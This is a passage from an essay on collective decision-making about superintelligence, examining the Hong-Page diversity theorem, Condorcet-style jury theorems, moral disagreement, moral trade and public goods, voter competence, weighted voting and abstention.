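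Averaging can also fail when a decision has several parts that have to fit together. Suppose an AI is safe if it is switched off or if at least 900 inspectors watch it, and unsafe if it runs with fewer. One plan keeps the AI off, with no inspectors, and another runs it 24 hours a day under 1,000 inspectors. Both plans are safe, but their average runs the AI 12 hours a day under 500 inspectors, which is unsafe. Each plan works because its parts suit one another, and averaging the parts separately ignores that. The safe plans lie in two separate regions, and the average falls in the gap between them. The average of safe plans would always be safe if every point on the straight line between any two safe plans were also safe. Groups can avoid the problem by voting on whole plans, but such a vote no longer moderates anything. Whether real parliaments and committees ever produce anything like an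 average is a separate question.

### "Diversity trumps ability"

People who think differently might also help one another find solutions that none of them would find alone. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, tried to prove that this effect can outweigh individual ability. In their model, a problem is a list of possible solutions, each with a value, and one is the best. A problem solver is a procedure that starts from any solution and stops at one that is at least as good. Group members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can move any further.

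The theorem has four main conditions:

- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one solver would move on to a different one.
- One solver has a higher average result than any other.
- A solver who takes a second turn straight after the first gains nothing.

It concludes that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperforms a group made up of the N₁ individually best of N randomly drawn solvers.

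Romaniega gives an example with three solvers and four solutions, a to d, where d is the best.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 scores 0.75 and the other two score 0.69 each. From a, solver 1 gets stuck at b, and so would a thousand copies of solver 1. Working together, the three solvers always reach d: solver 1 moves from a to b, solver 2 from b to c, and solver 1 from c to d. Solvers 2 and 3 together also outperform solver 1 by the theorem's own measure, averaging 0.81 because between them they get from a to c, although Romaniega says that a group without solver 1 could not outperform it here. Complementary skills therefore do improve performance in this model.

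In *The Difference*, Page called the result as true as 1 + 1 = 2. He also applied it to hiring, advising firms that choose two hundred employees from thousands of smart applicants to look for difference and not simply take the top scorers. In *Making the Difference*, he used the same reasoning to explain why organisations with diverse employees often perform best.

### Thompson's critique and the replies

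The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. She illustrates the proof with a die whose faces represent six types of solver, of which type 1 is the best. A random group, picked by throwing the die 50 times, will almost certainly contain all six types, so by assumption it always finds the best solution. The 50 best solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of type 1, which by assumption do no better than a single copy. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every type of solver with one type working alone.

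Hiring does not work this way, because applicants are not clones and a firm cannot draw 50 people from a pool of six. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, whereas ten human painters would not. If the second-best and third-best solvers could join the expert group, the theorem would no longer guarantee that the random group wins. This objection seems to me decisive against basing hiring advice on the theorem, as Page does, though the advice may have merit on other grounds.

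Thompson's other mathematical objection is easier to answer. She gave a case in which solvers move back and forth between two equally good solutions and never reach the best one. The case satisfies Hong and Page's conditions as written, yet the group does no better than its best member. Daniel Kuehn, whose reply *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls her criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", proposed a tie-breaking rule. Romaniega answers that a tie-break would only choose between the two mediocre solutions. Page responded in a letter that his condition requires that, for every solution except the best, some solver can find a better one. That requirement does rescue the theorem. Romaniega objects that the book words the condition differently, and that the letter's stronger wording comes even closer to assuming the conclusion.

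Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which avoids the problem with clones. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a value. Each of the 6,840 possible solvers was a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, and it moved forward by one of its steps whenever that led to a better solution. A team of ten solvers picked at random beat a team of the ten with the best individual scores. Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. To test this, she built groups with the highest possible diversity rating, a measure that counts the positions where two lists differ. These groups did worse than the median random group.

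In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer defends the diversity explanation and says that the dispute shows a need for clearer measures of diversity. The lists that Thompson printed from one of her runs support him. Her rating made the random group only slightly more diverse than the best group, at 131 against 120. But the ten best solvers used only 10 different step sizes between them, while the ten random ones used 19 of the possible 20. A group gets stuck only where none of its steps leads to anything better, so the random group had nearly twice as many step sizes that might get it unstuck. The rating misses this because it counts the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, so ten lists can get the maximum rating while using only ten step sizes between them. Thompson's test therefore doesn't show that diversity was irrelevant.

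It is less clear how far the simulation applies outside its own setting. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups tend to search more widely than experts when there are many possible ways of searching and the problem is rugged, meaning that good solutions are scattered among bad ones. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research found diversity matters more for estimating quantities and ability matters more for hard technical problems. Work on controlling a superintelligence would include many hard technical problems.

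### From the theorem to democracy

Landemore built part of her case for democracy on Hong and Page's result. She argued that if cognitive diversity matters more than individual competence, and nobody can foresee which problems politics will bring, then the easiest way to be sure of having the right mix of minds is to include everyone. She called this step "Numbers Trump Ability". The same reasoning led her to favour replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones. *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) reports that people have typically taken the Hong-Page result to favour democracy over epistocracy, or rule by experts.

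Romaniega disputes this step. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, so it covers only groups whose members all meet a standard of ability, and adding people without checking them could break that condition. He concludes that the corrected argument supports including everyone above a threshold, which is a form of epistocracy. Landemore, as he quotes her, holds that deliberation filters out bad reasoning, so one more uninformed voice can at most delay the right conclusion. That may be true of some well-run assemblies, but the theorem assumes it without justification. Romaniega also finds a tension in her account, because under the theorem's conditions a large random group always reaches the best answer unanimously, while Landemore herself writes that deliberation rarely produces unanimity.

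To show how much Hong and Page's theorem depends on its assumptions, Romaniega proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion, "ability trumps diversity". He gives the diverse group one member who makes one solution worse, and he assumes that a group stops searching as soon as one member reverses another's step. The diverse group then sometimes gets stuck, while a more uniform group of able solvers always succeeds. But this result depends just as heavily on its assumptions. A real group would not have to give up at the first disagreement, and the able group succeeds because Romaniega gives it a member who can make progress wherever the others are stuck. He does not claim that his theorem has any social content, and uses it only to argue that Hong and Page's theorem has none either.

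Even if the theorem's conditions held for some political questions, a one-off decision about superintelligence would fit the model badly. Solvers in the model can compare the value of their current solution with that of an alternative before they switch, and they can repeat this until they find no more improvements. Voters deciding on an irreversible deployment cannot see what either choice is worth until it is too late to try the other. The solvers also value solutions on the same scale, so any change that one solver counts as an improvement is an improvement for all of them.

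## Whether votes about superintelligence have correct answers

Condorcet's theorem applies only if one option is already correct when people vote, and averaging can bring a group closer to the truth only if there is one. A criminal trial meets this condition, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. An electorate that controlled a superintelligence would face many kinds of question, and some may have no correct answer.

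### Facts, risks and values

"Will this safeguard hold for a year?" is a factual question, and after a year we can see who was right. But the theorem also requires that the vote not influence the answer, and a carelessly worded ballot can violate this condition. If the electorate votes that the safeguard will hold, for example, the engineers might send half the inspectors home and so cause it to fail. Asking whether the safeguard would hold for a year under 1,000 inspectors avoids the problem, because the answer doesn't depend on the vote. However, nobody will learn the answer if the electorate votes to keep the system switched off.

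The question "Is the risk worth taking?" mixes facts with values. Suppose everyone accepts the engineers' estimate that a new system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 98 per cent chance of succeeding. If a disaster would be L times as bad as success would be good, the gamble is worth taking when 0.98 is greater than 0.02 × L, that is, when L is below 49. Someone who thinks a disaster would be 20 times as bad votes yes, and someone who thinks it would be 100 times as bad votes no. They agree on every fact, and a better estimate of the risk would lead them to vote the same way only if it moved the threshold below 20 or above 100.

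A group can handle a mixed question by voting on each premise separately and then accepting whatever conclusion follows. Dietrich and Spiekermann's entry on jury theorems in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the premise-based procedure. Here the premises could be that the chance of disaster is at most 2 per cent and that L is below 49. The jury theorem could then support the vote on the first premise even if it had no bearing on the second.

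Voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion can give opposite results. Suppose people support deployment only if they accept two premises. Also suppose that a third of voters accept both, a third accept only the first, and a third accept only the second. Two thirds accept each premise, so the premise-based procedure approves deployment, although two thirds of voters oppose it. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, which method is more likely to give the correct answer depends mainly on whether voters judge the premises or the conclusion better.

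What the far future should contain is mostly a question of value. Two people could agree exactly on what it would be like to fill distant galaxies with happy people, or to leave them empty, and still disagree about which is better. A "correct" answer could be one that matches a moral fact that holds whatever anyone thinks, as moral realists believe. It could be one that fits principles people have agreed on, which is roughly the constructivist view of morality. It could be correct only for a particular person, because it serves that person's interests or values. Or there might be no correct answer, just as there is none about which flavour of ice cream to prefer.

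### Correct answers without moral realism

The jury theorems do not require moral realism. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that they need only "process-independent" correctness, meaning that the right answer does not depend on who votes, how they discuss the question or how they count the votes. Constructivism can satisfy this condition if a society settled its principles before the vote. Suppose a country's citizens have long agreed that the state may not punish anyone without a hearing. If they vote on whether a superintelligence may freeze suspects' bank accounts, the question of whether the proposal respects that principle has a correct answer. Voters can get it wrong, for instance by misunderstanding what the AI would do.

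This condition rules out defining the correct answer as whatever the majority decides. Under that definition, a committee of three would always be right, just like an electorate of millions, so adding voters would not make the group more accurate.

Constructivism also provides answers only where people have already constructed them. No society has settled what it owes digital minds or how many to create. A vote on these questions would help construct the answers, so voters would have no existing answer to track. A worldwide vote would be harder still, because different societies have settled on different principles.

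A constructivist could reply that the correct answer is the one people would reach if they reflected for long enough, which also doesn't depend on the vote. But there may be no single such answer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people with different starting points and ways of reflecting would probably end up in different places. Even two people who came to believe in maximising total happiness would have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. The essay is not much more hopeful if moral realism is true, because it expects the true morality to seem weird and even alien to most people, who might then not want to act on it. A vote about the far future would then have a correct answer that most voters might reject. These are predictions about reflection that nobody has yet carried out,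 so they are only reasons for doubt.

Russell Muirhead, a political theorist, has a more basic objection to Landemore's case for democracy. He thinks much of politics is a contest over what counts as a problem, and that no single definition is the right one. On moral controversies, the best course is often to balance competing claims, which leaves many people dissatisfied. People who accept the same facts might still disagree about whether a superintelligence should begin by curing diseases, ending poverty or making other AI systems safe.

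Dietrich and Spiekermann think that political questions are often ambiguous rather than lacking correct answers. The question in a presidential election could be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and the jury theorems can apply once people settle which it is. This answers part of Muirhead's objection, but his point applies again to the choice between the two questions.

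Muirhead concludes that the value of democracy lies in the legitimacy of its procedure. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* (2016) replies that purely procedural accounts of legitimacy fail, so democracy's legitimacy must rest partly on its ability to make good decisions. The philosopher David Estlund gave a well-known argument for this. Tossing a coin treats everyone equally, so if equal treatment were all that mattered, a coin toss would be as good as a vote. Few people would want a coin toss to settle whether to release a superintelligence. However, a coin toss ignores what people want as well as what they know, so the example shows only that a good procedure must respond to something about the voters, which could be their wishes rather than their knowledge.

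### Doubt about moral truth

Steingrüber and Baum trace the case for democratic control of an AI's values to doubt about moral truth. Reasonable people disagree deeply about what an AI should do, and ethical theories give conflicting answers. It is therefore rational to be uncertain about what is right, whether there is a moral truth at all, whether it is the same for everyone and how anyone could discover it. Someone who knew the right rules for an AI could justify imposing them by showing that they are right. Since nobody can do this, supporters of democracy instead offer the political justification that the rules are legitimate because the people who live under them had a say.

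Steingrüber and Baum say only that the jury theorem's assumption of a correct answer "might be in tension" with this doubt, and they are right to be cautious. Someone who denies that moral truths exist can't apply the theorem to questions of value, but someone who is merely unsure can argue that a large electorate is more likely to find the correct answer if there is one, and that asking many people loses no accuracy if there isn't.

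This argument works, but it is weaker if we doubt that a correct answer exists or that voters tend to find it. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a question about the far future has a correct answer. If it has one, they think there is a 60 per cent chance that each voter is right 55 per cent of the time and a 40 per cent chance that each is right 45 per cent of the time. A single voter then finds the correct answer with probability 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.51. A vast electorate with independent errors is almost certainly right in the first case and almost certainly wrong in the second, so it finds the correct answer with probability of about 0.60. Replacing one voter with billions therefore adds nine percentage points if there is a correct answer, and 4.5 points on average given the even chance that there is none.

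Doubt about existence only halves the gain, but doubt about moral knowledge can eliminate it. If the two levels of competence were equally likely, one voter and a billion voters would both be right half the time. Steingrüber and Baum list this uncertainty. People unsure how anyone could discover moral truths have little basis for believing that voters tend to discover them.

Even a competent majority may be answering the wrong question if it votes for the moral view it finds most likely. Suppose every voter thinks it 60 per cent likely that creating digital workers who enjoy servitude is harmless, and 40 per cent likely that it is a grave wrong. Creating them brings a gain of 1 if it is harmless and a loss of 10 if it is wrong. If the ballot asks whether creating them is wrong, everyone votes no and the workers are created. But weighting the gain and loss by their probabilities gives an expected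 value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so the voters would do better to refuse.

Philosophers call this way of choosing "maximising expected choiceworthiness". Steingrüber and Baum point out that a panel of experts could use it too, which would give the experts their own justification for the rules they choose. A vote also rests on contested moral assumptions, since somebody must first decide that votes should be equal and who may cast them.

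### When voters have different interests

On some questions, the correct answer may differ from person to person. For example, a rule that directs a superintelligence to automate office work could be good for shareholders and bad for office workers. *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance* (Miller 1996) restates Miller's 1986 extension of the jury theorem to such cases. It defines a voter's true interest as the preference the voter would have if completely informed, and competence as the probability of voting for it. The outcome is "correct" if the option that serves the larger group wins.

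Let M be the share of voters whose true interests lie with the majority, and p the competence of every voter. The majority's option receives votes from members of the larger group who judge correctly and from members of the smaller group who judge wrongly, so its expected share is

s = pM + (1 − p)(1 − M)

If M is 0.6 and p is 0.55, s is 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.51. Whenever p and M are both above one half, so is s, and a large enough electorate will almost certainly choose the majority's option. A voter picked at random from the population supports that option with probability s, so the figures for Condorcet's theorem carry over with s in place of competence. When s is 0.51, a random committee of 101 people sides with the majority's interests only 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 98 per cent for a random group of 10,001. A small committee could side against the majority's interests even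 if its members knew their own interests perfectly, because the minority might get most of the seats by chance.

The result changes if one side understands its interests better than the other. Write r for the competence of the smaller group. The majority's option can expect to win when

M × (p − ½) > (1 − M) × (r − ½)

If the groups split 60–40 and competence is 0.55 in the larger group and 0.60 in the smaller one, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.04. The smaller group's option then gets 51 per cent of the vote, and its victory becomes more certain as the electorate grows. This is a serious risk for votes on AI, because the people who build or own the systems will often understand how a proposal would affect their interests better than other voters understand how it would affect theirs.

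Miller used surveys from the 1984 and 1988 American elections to test whether mistakes cancel out. For each of several issues, he compared a simulated referendum with a simulated election in which people chose the candidate whose position they believed to be closer to their own. Many respondents were wrong about the candidates' positions, but the two results differed little. But Miller took people's opinions on the issues as given, so his comparison can't show that they knew their own interests.

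Some questions combine shared and conflicting interests. *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) models an election in which one option is better for everyone in some circumstances, voters disagree about which is better in others, and nobody knows which circumstances hold. It gives conditions under which the majority's probability of choosing correctly does not approach 1, however large the electorate. For example, suppose a new system might be a breakthrough that benefits everyone, or an ordinary product that puts 60 per cent of voters out of work. If those voters' evidence is too weak to overcome their fear of losing work, they will always vote no, and the electorate will reject every breakthrough, even though all the voters would have wanted it had they known.

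A result can be "correct" in Miller's sense and still be terrible for the minority. If a proposal gives 51 per cent of people a small gain and takes nearly everything from the other 49 per cent, its passing counts as correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann raise this objection and describe an alternative standard that adds up everyone's gains and losses, which has a related theorem. If a single vote permanently fixed a superintelligence's rules, the minority could never recover what it lost.

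Which outcome counts as correct in Miller's result also depends on who has a vote. A national electorate tracks the interests of most people in that nation, and a dictator who knows their own interests always chooses correctly, because they are the only voter. The result therefore supports wide control only for someone who already believes that everybody affected should count.

### Trading across moral differences

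Wide control can also have advantages that do not depend on any correct answer. People with different values can bargain so that each gets most of what they want. In an example from Forethought, most people want a future of familiar human prosperity, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other reachable galaxies, both may get nearly everything they want. A single ruler with the majority's tastes would have no need to make this deal.

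The gains depend on people wanting different things. Two groups that each want every galaxy for their own purposes have little to offer each other, unless some use of a galaxy satisfies both. Similar values can make a bargain harder. In the essay's example, two people both care most about worship but worship different gods. Either of them would find a better trading partner in someone who cares mainly about the environment, because that person would compete with them less for the same resources.

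Majority voting doesn't automatically produce such deals. A majority could ban something it doesn't particularly value but a minority values highly, such as the minority's preferred use of distant galaxies. The minority can bargain only if it holds something the majority wants, such as a share of resources or a veto. Moral trade therefore supports spreading bargaining power widely, under joint rules that enforce the deals, much more than it supports a single worldwide vote in which 51 per cent take everything.

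Forethought believes one moral view may be correct, and it values trade partly because the people who hold that view may be a small minority. But trade improves the outcome by each party's own standards whether or not any of those standards is correct.

Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, he loses resources he would have used well, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. On moral views that weigh suffering heavily, the harm from a few such cases could outweigh all the good in the future. If a unit of resources spent on causing suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness does good, then spending 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats outweighs the good done by the other 99 per cent.

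Laws could forbid threats, but Forethought is not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. Forethought has not studied the problem in depth, and little public research exists, partly because discussing threats might encourage them. A single ruler would have no rivals to threaten or be threatened by, so the danger of threats is an argument for concentrated power. The strength of that argument depends on how well shared institutions could prevent threats.

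### Paying for what everyone values a little

People with different values may also have some values in common, though they hold them weakly. Many people would like poverty in distant countries to end, but few would pay much towards it alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calls something that many people want for moral reasons a moral public good. In its simplest example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy filled with simulations of themselves at 1,000, and a galaxy filled with something everyone likes, such as flourishing civilisations, at 1. Nobody values anyone else's simulations. Acting alone, each person chooses simulations and gets 1,000. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each person gets 1,000,000, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

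Forethought also models a richer case with $100 trillion to spend. People want necessities first, and each further dollar spent on them is worth less than the last. A dollar spent on simulations is always worth 0.025 units to the person who owns them. A dollar spent on the shared good is worth five trillionths of a unit to each person, so if ten billion people each contribute a dollar, each person gains 0.05 units.

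| Who decides | Necessities | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | nothing |
| Ten billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| Ten billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

The agreement is worthwhile once the number of people exceeds the ratio of what a dollar of private spending is worth to each of them to what a dollar of the shared good is worth. In this example, that ratio is five billion. Forethought thinks that ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, so sharing power among thousands or millions of people could be worthwhile. By contrast, averaging independent proposals improves little as a group grows beyond about a hundred members.

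Each person would still prefer to let the others pay, so if ownership is wide but nobody can be made to contribute, the shared good gets nothing, as the table shows. Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that solve this problem, even with superintelligent help. It favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for. That is close to collective control, and it has the familiar drawback that some people will pay for things they don't value while their own favourite causes get nothing.

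The conclusion also depends on how people want to divide money between themselves and shared goods. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, even when they learn that some charities achieve far more than others. If people go on behaving like this, neither coordination nor spreading power widely will increase spending on shared goods. A single ruler could even leave more for shared goods than many people would. If everyone insisted on $400 for themselves before giving anything and had no other private wants, the ruler would keep $400 and leave the rest for the shared good, whereas ten billion people would keep $4 trillion.

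A dictator might also have a more exotic reason to be generous, based on a theory called evidential cooperation in large worlds. According to this theory, a person's choice is evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose, even if they can never communicate. A dictator who accepted it could take their own decision to fund the shared good as evidence that countless others would do the same. The number of people holding power on Earth would then matter much less.

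People may share bad values. Forethought mentions that they might join together to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than if everybody had spent the money on themselves. People also won't always fund the values that the most people share. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a dollar spent on the nation a hundred times as much as a dollar spent on humanity as a whole, so pooling money with a billion compatriots is worth ten times as much to the nationalist as pooling it with all ten billion people on Earth.

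## Whether voters are competent enough

Even when a question about superintelligence has a correct answer, Condorcet's jury theorem favours a large electorate only if its members are right more often than wrong. Most people know little about how AI systems work and have little reason to learn, because one vote among a hundred million almost never changes a result. Defenders of democracy usually reply that voters' ignorance does no harm as long as their mistakes cancel out.

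### The miracle of aggregation

Political scientists call the cancelling out of random errors the "miracle of aggregation". Suppose a million people vote on whether a safeguard for a superintelligence is adequate. One per cent of them understand the question and vote correctly, and the other 990,000 vote at random. The random votes will split almost evenly, with about 495,000 for each side, and chance will seldom shift either figure by more than 1,500. The 10,000 informed votes therefore decide the result, which is the same as if every voter had understood the question.

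This works only if the uninformed voters don't lean either way. If 51 per cent of them favour the wrong answer, the correct answer gets 485,100 of their votes plus the 10,000 informed votes, and loses by 9,800. In a bigger electorate with the same proportions, the wrong result is even more certain. A lean of just over half a percentage point is enough to cancel out the informed voters.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that people's mistakes about economics do lean one way. He used a 1996 survey of about 1,500 members of the American public and 250 economists. It listed possible reasons why the economy was not doing better and asked both groups whether each was a major reason, a minor one or no reason at all. The public blamed foreign aid, immigration, companies sending jobs abroad and technology displacing workers much more than the economists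 did. Caplan concluded that most people underrate markets, underrate dealings with foreigners, judge prosperity by the number of jobs rather than by what workers produce, and think the economy is in worse shape than it is.

A gap between the public and economists shows that the public is biased only if the economists are right. Economists might disagree with the public because they are richer and have safer jobs, or because of their politics. To test this, Caplan estimated how the public would have answered with the same income, job security and political views but an economist's education. This "enlightened public" sided mostly with the economists, which makes self-interest a poor explanation of the gap. But an economist's education may pass on mistakes as well as knowledge, or people who choose to study economics may differ from others in ways the survey didn't record.

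Caplan's evidence may not apply to AI. Economists who dismissed the worry about technology displacing workers were judging the machines of 1996, and the public's lean could be correct for a superintelligence that can do nearly every job. But his argument still requires defenders of the miracle of aggregation to show that uninformed voters have no lean on questions about AI, which is hard because a lean of half a point is too small for most opinion polls to detect.

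### When voters differ in competence

In the example of the million voters, average competence is 0.505, because 99 per cent of them are right half the time and 1 per cent are always right. In 1989 Boland, and separately Owen, Grofman and Feld, published generalisations of Condorcet's theorem for voters of differing competence. If average competence stays above one half by a fixed margin, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows, even if many members do worse than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this preserves only the less believable of Condorcet's two conclusions, that an enormous group is almost certain to be right. A larger group may now be less reliable than a smaller one.

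The fixed margin is essential, as Paroush showed in 1998. Suppose voter number k has a competence of 0.5 + 0.4/k, so the first voter has 0.9, the second 0.7 and the third 0.63. Every voter does better than chance, but the first voter alone is right 90 per cent of the time, a majority of the first three 85 per cent, and a majority of the first 1,001 about 57 per cent. A majority of a million voters is hardly better than a coin toss. Each new voter adds less knowledge than the one before but at least as much random noise, so the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows.

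Adding just two weaker members can make a group less reliable. Three experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.896. If two people with a competence of 0.55 join them, that probability falls to 0.847. The newcomers correct a wrong decision 2.9 per cent of the time, when both are right and only one expert is, but they overturn a correct decision 7.8 per cent of the time, when both are wrong and exactly two experts are right.

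The two newcomers would have helped only if the square of each one's odds of being right exceeded an expert's odds. An expert with a competence of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, so each newcomer would need odds better than 2 to 1, which means a competence above two thirds.

Whether bigger groups are better therefore depends on how their members are chosen. If a committee starts with the most knowledgeable people and works down the list, each new member is weaker than the last, and the best size may be small. If members are drawn by lot, a larger committee is no weaker on average than a smaller one. Each vote is right with a probability equal to the population's average competence, so Condorcet's original theorem applies. If the average person is better than chance, the theorem implies that an assembly of 1,000 chosen by lot is more likely to be right than one of ten, but not that either would do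 better than ten people picked for their knowledge.

Competence can also depend on the size of the group. The encyclopedia notes that members of a large, anonymous body may feel less responsible and put less effort into judging correctly, and that some bodies are too large to deliberate well. If a committee grows from 101 members to 10,001 and reduced effort lowers their competence from 0.60 to 0.51, the larger group's majority is only about as likely to be correct as the smaller group's was.

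### Three experts or ten thousand citizens

Adding two weaker voters made the panel less accurate, but thousands of weak voters can outperform the three experts. The experts' majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If voters are independent and each is right with probability 0.51, a majority vote of 1,001 is right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 10,001 about 98 per cent.

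An advocate of expert rule would answer by enlarging the panel. A majority of 25 experts, each with a 0.8 chance of being right, is correct more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and it takes about 28,000 voters at 0.51 to match that. A national electorate is far larger, but at these sizes both groups are almost certain to be right, so their accuracy barely differs.

Misjudging competence matters much more for a large electorate than for a panel of three experts. If the experts' true competence is 0.78 rather than 0.80, the panel is right 87.6 per cent of the time instead of 89.6. If the voters' true competence is 0.49 rather than 0.51, an electorate of millions is almost always wrong instead of almost always right. Someone would therefore need to be about 90 per cent sure that the voters' average competence is above one half to expect a huge electorate to do better than the three experts.

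### Estlund, Brennan and the choice of experts

Steingrüber and Baum's point that supporters of epistocracy can also use the jury theorem, by letting only experts vote, is therefore a serious challenge. David Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that even if some people are more competent than others, nobody can identify them in a way that every reasonable person would have to accept, and those who lose their say are entitled to such a justification before they obey. A diploma is a poor proxy for competence, and an educated group may share biases, perhaps still unnoticed, that do more harm than its education does good. This concern applies to superintelligence, since many of the people who understand frontier AI best earn their living from building it.

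Estlund's argument is about who may rule, so it doesn't show that the public is more accurate than experts. On his argument, an expert panel could make a better decision than the public and still have no right to make it.

Jason Brennan answers in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people also have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions. A defendant can reasonably object to being convicted by jurors who slept through the evidence, and Brennan thinks people can object in much the same way when voters impose a policy they haven't considered. Giving everyone a vote is therefore not neutral and must pass Estlund's test too. Brennan also argues that a competence standard can be set despite disagreement about borderline cases, since countries exclude children from voting although any age limit is somewhat arbitrary.

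One of the schemes he discusses would let everyone keep the vote. The state would record what people want, their background and their score on a test of basic political facts, then estimate what the same population would choose if it were better informed. This would turn Caplan's method for constructing an enlightened public into a form of government.

Brennan's first reply shows that equal voting needs a defence, but Estlund still has a good one. Equal voting doesn't assume that one citizen's judgement is better than another's, so it requires less of the people who have to accept the result. The permanence of a decision about superintelligence makes both equal voting and letting a panel exclude voters riskier. A careless electorate could ruin the future, and people whom a panel excluded might never get a chance to vote it out. A test of basic facts would also help less here than in ordinary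 politics, because it could identify people who know what an AI company does, but not people who can judge whether a system more intelligent than any human is safe.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest that the public and experts could share the work of deciding how an AI should behave, which involves finding the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is and combining them into a verdict. For example, the public could supply most of the reasons, and experts could add those that people overlooked. But Steingrüber and Baum also caution defenders of public control against simply assuming that experts are biased. Someone has to estimate how biased the experts are and show that a public process doesn't have the same fault.

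### Weighting votes

Instead of excluding the less competent, a group could give their votes less weight. If two options are equally likely to be correct at the start, a vote from an independent voter of competence p multiplies the odds in favour of the option they chose by p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best weight for each vote is

log(p / (1 − p))

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that when voters are independent and the two kinds of error are equally bad, no rule gives a higher chance of a correct decision than weighting each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. With natural logarithms, a voter who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39 and one who is right 51% of the time gets 0.04, so the first counts for about 35 of the second. A person who only guesses gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right 49% of the time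 gets a negative weight, because their vote is slight evidence for the other option.

With these weights, adding voters never makes the group less accurate. The two newcomers at 0.55 who made the panel of three less accurate would have a weight of 0.2 each, together too little to overturn even a 2–1 split among the experts, so the panel's accuracy would stay at 0.896. The table shows what happens when the three experts at 0.8 vote together with members of the public at 0.51.

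| Who decides | With 1,001 members of the public | With 10,001 members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| The public alone | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| The three experts alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Everyone, with one vote each | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Everyone, with the best weights | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The weighted group slightly outperforms both the public and the experts, but the formula needs each person's competence as an input. If officials credit guessers with a competence of 0.8, random votes get too much weight. Officials who can choose the weights can also use them to decide the result. Weighted voting therefore needs an answer to Estlund's question about who is competent as much as expert rule does.

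### Letting the unsure abstain

Voters could also weight themselves by abstaining when they think they are unreliable. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for groups that do this. Each voter has a fixed competence that they don't know. They first work through practice tasks, learning privately after each one whether they were right. Their belief about their own competence starts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each success or failure shifts it. In the final round, they vote only if their confidence that they are better than chance exceeds a threshold. Someone who was right on three of five tasks would be about 65 per cent confident, so they would vote under a threshold of 50 per cent and abstain under one of 75 per cent.

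According to the theorem, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. The theorem assumes that errors are independent, that the average competence of all members (including those who will abstain) stays above one half by a fixed margin, and that the threshold never becomes so strict that competent voters stop taking part.

Karge also simulated a group in which half the members had a competence of 0.35 and the other half 0.75, for an average of 0.55. Members did 19 practice tasks before the vote. Groups whose members could abstain did better than groups in which everyone voted, and better than groups in which everyone had a competence of 0.55. This effect can be checked by hand. With a threshold of 50 per cent, members vote if they got at least ten of the 19 tasks right. Nearly all the strong members do, but only about 9 per cent of the weak ones, so average competence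 among those who vote rises to about 0.72. In a group of 50, this raises the chance that the majority is right from roughly 75 per cent to 99 per cent. When the threshold was very strict, though, even the strong members often missed it, and the group did worse.

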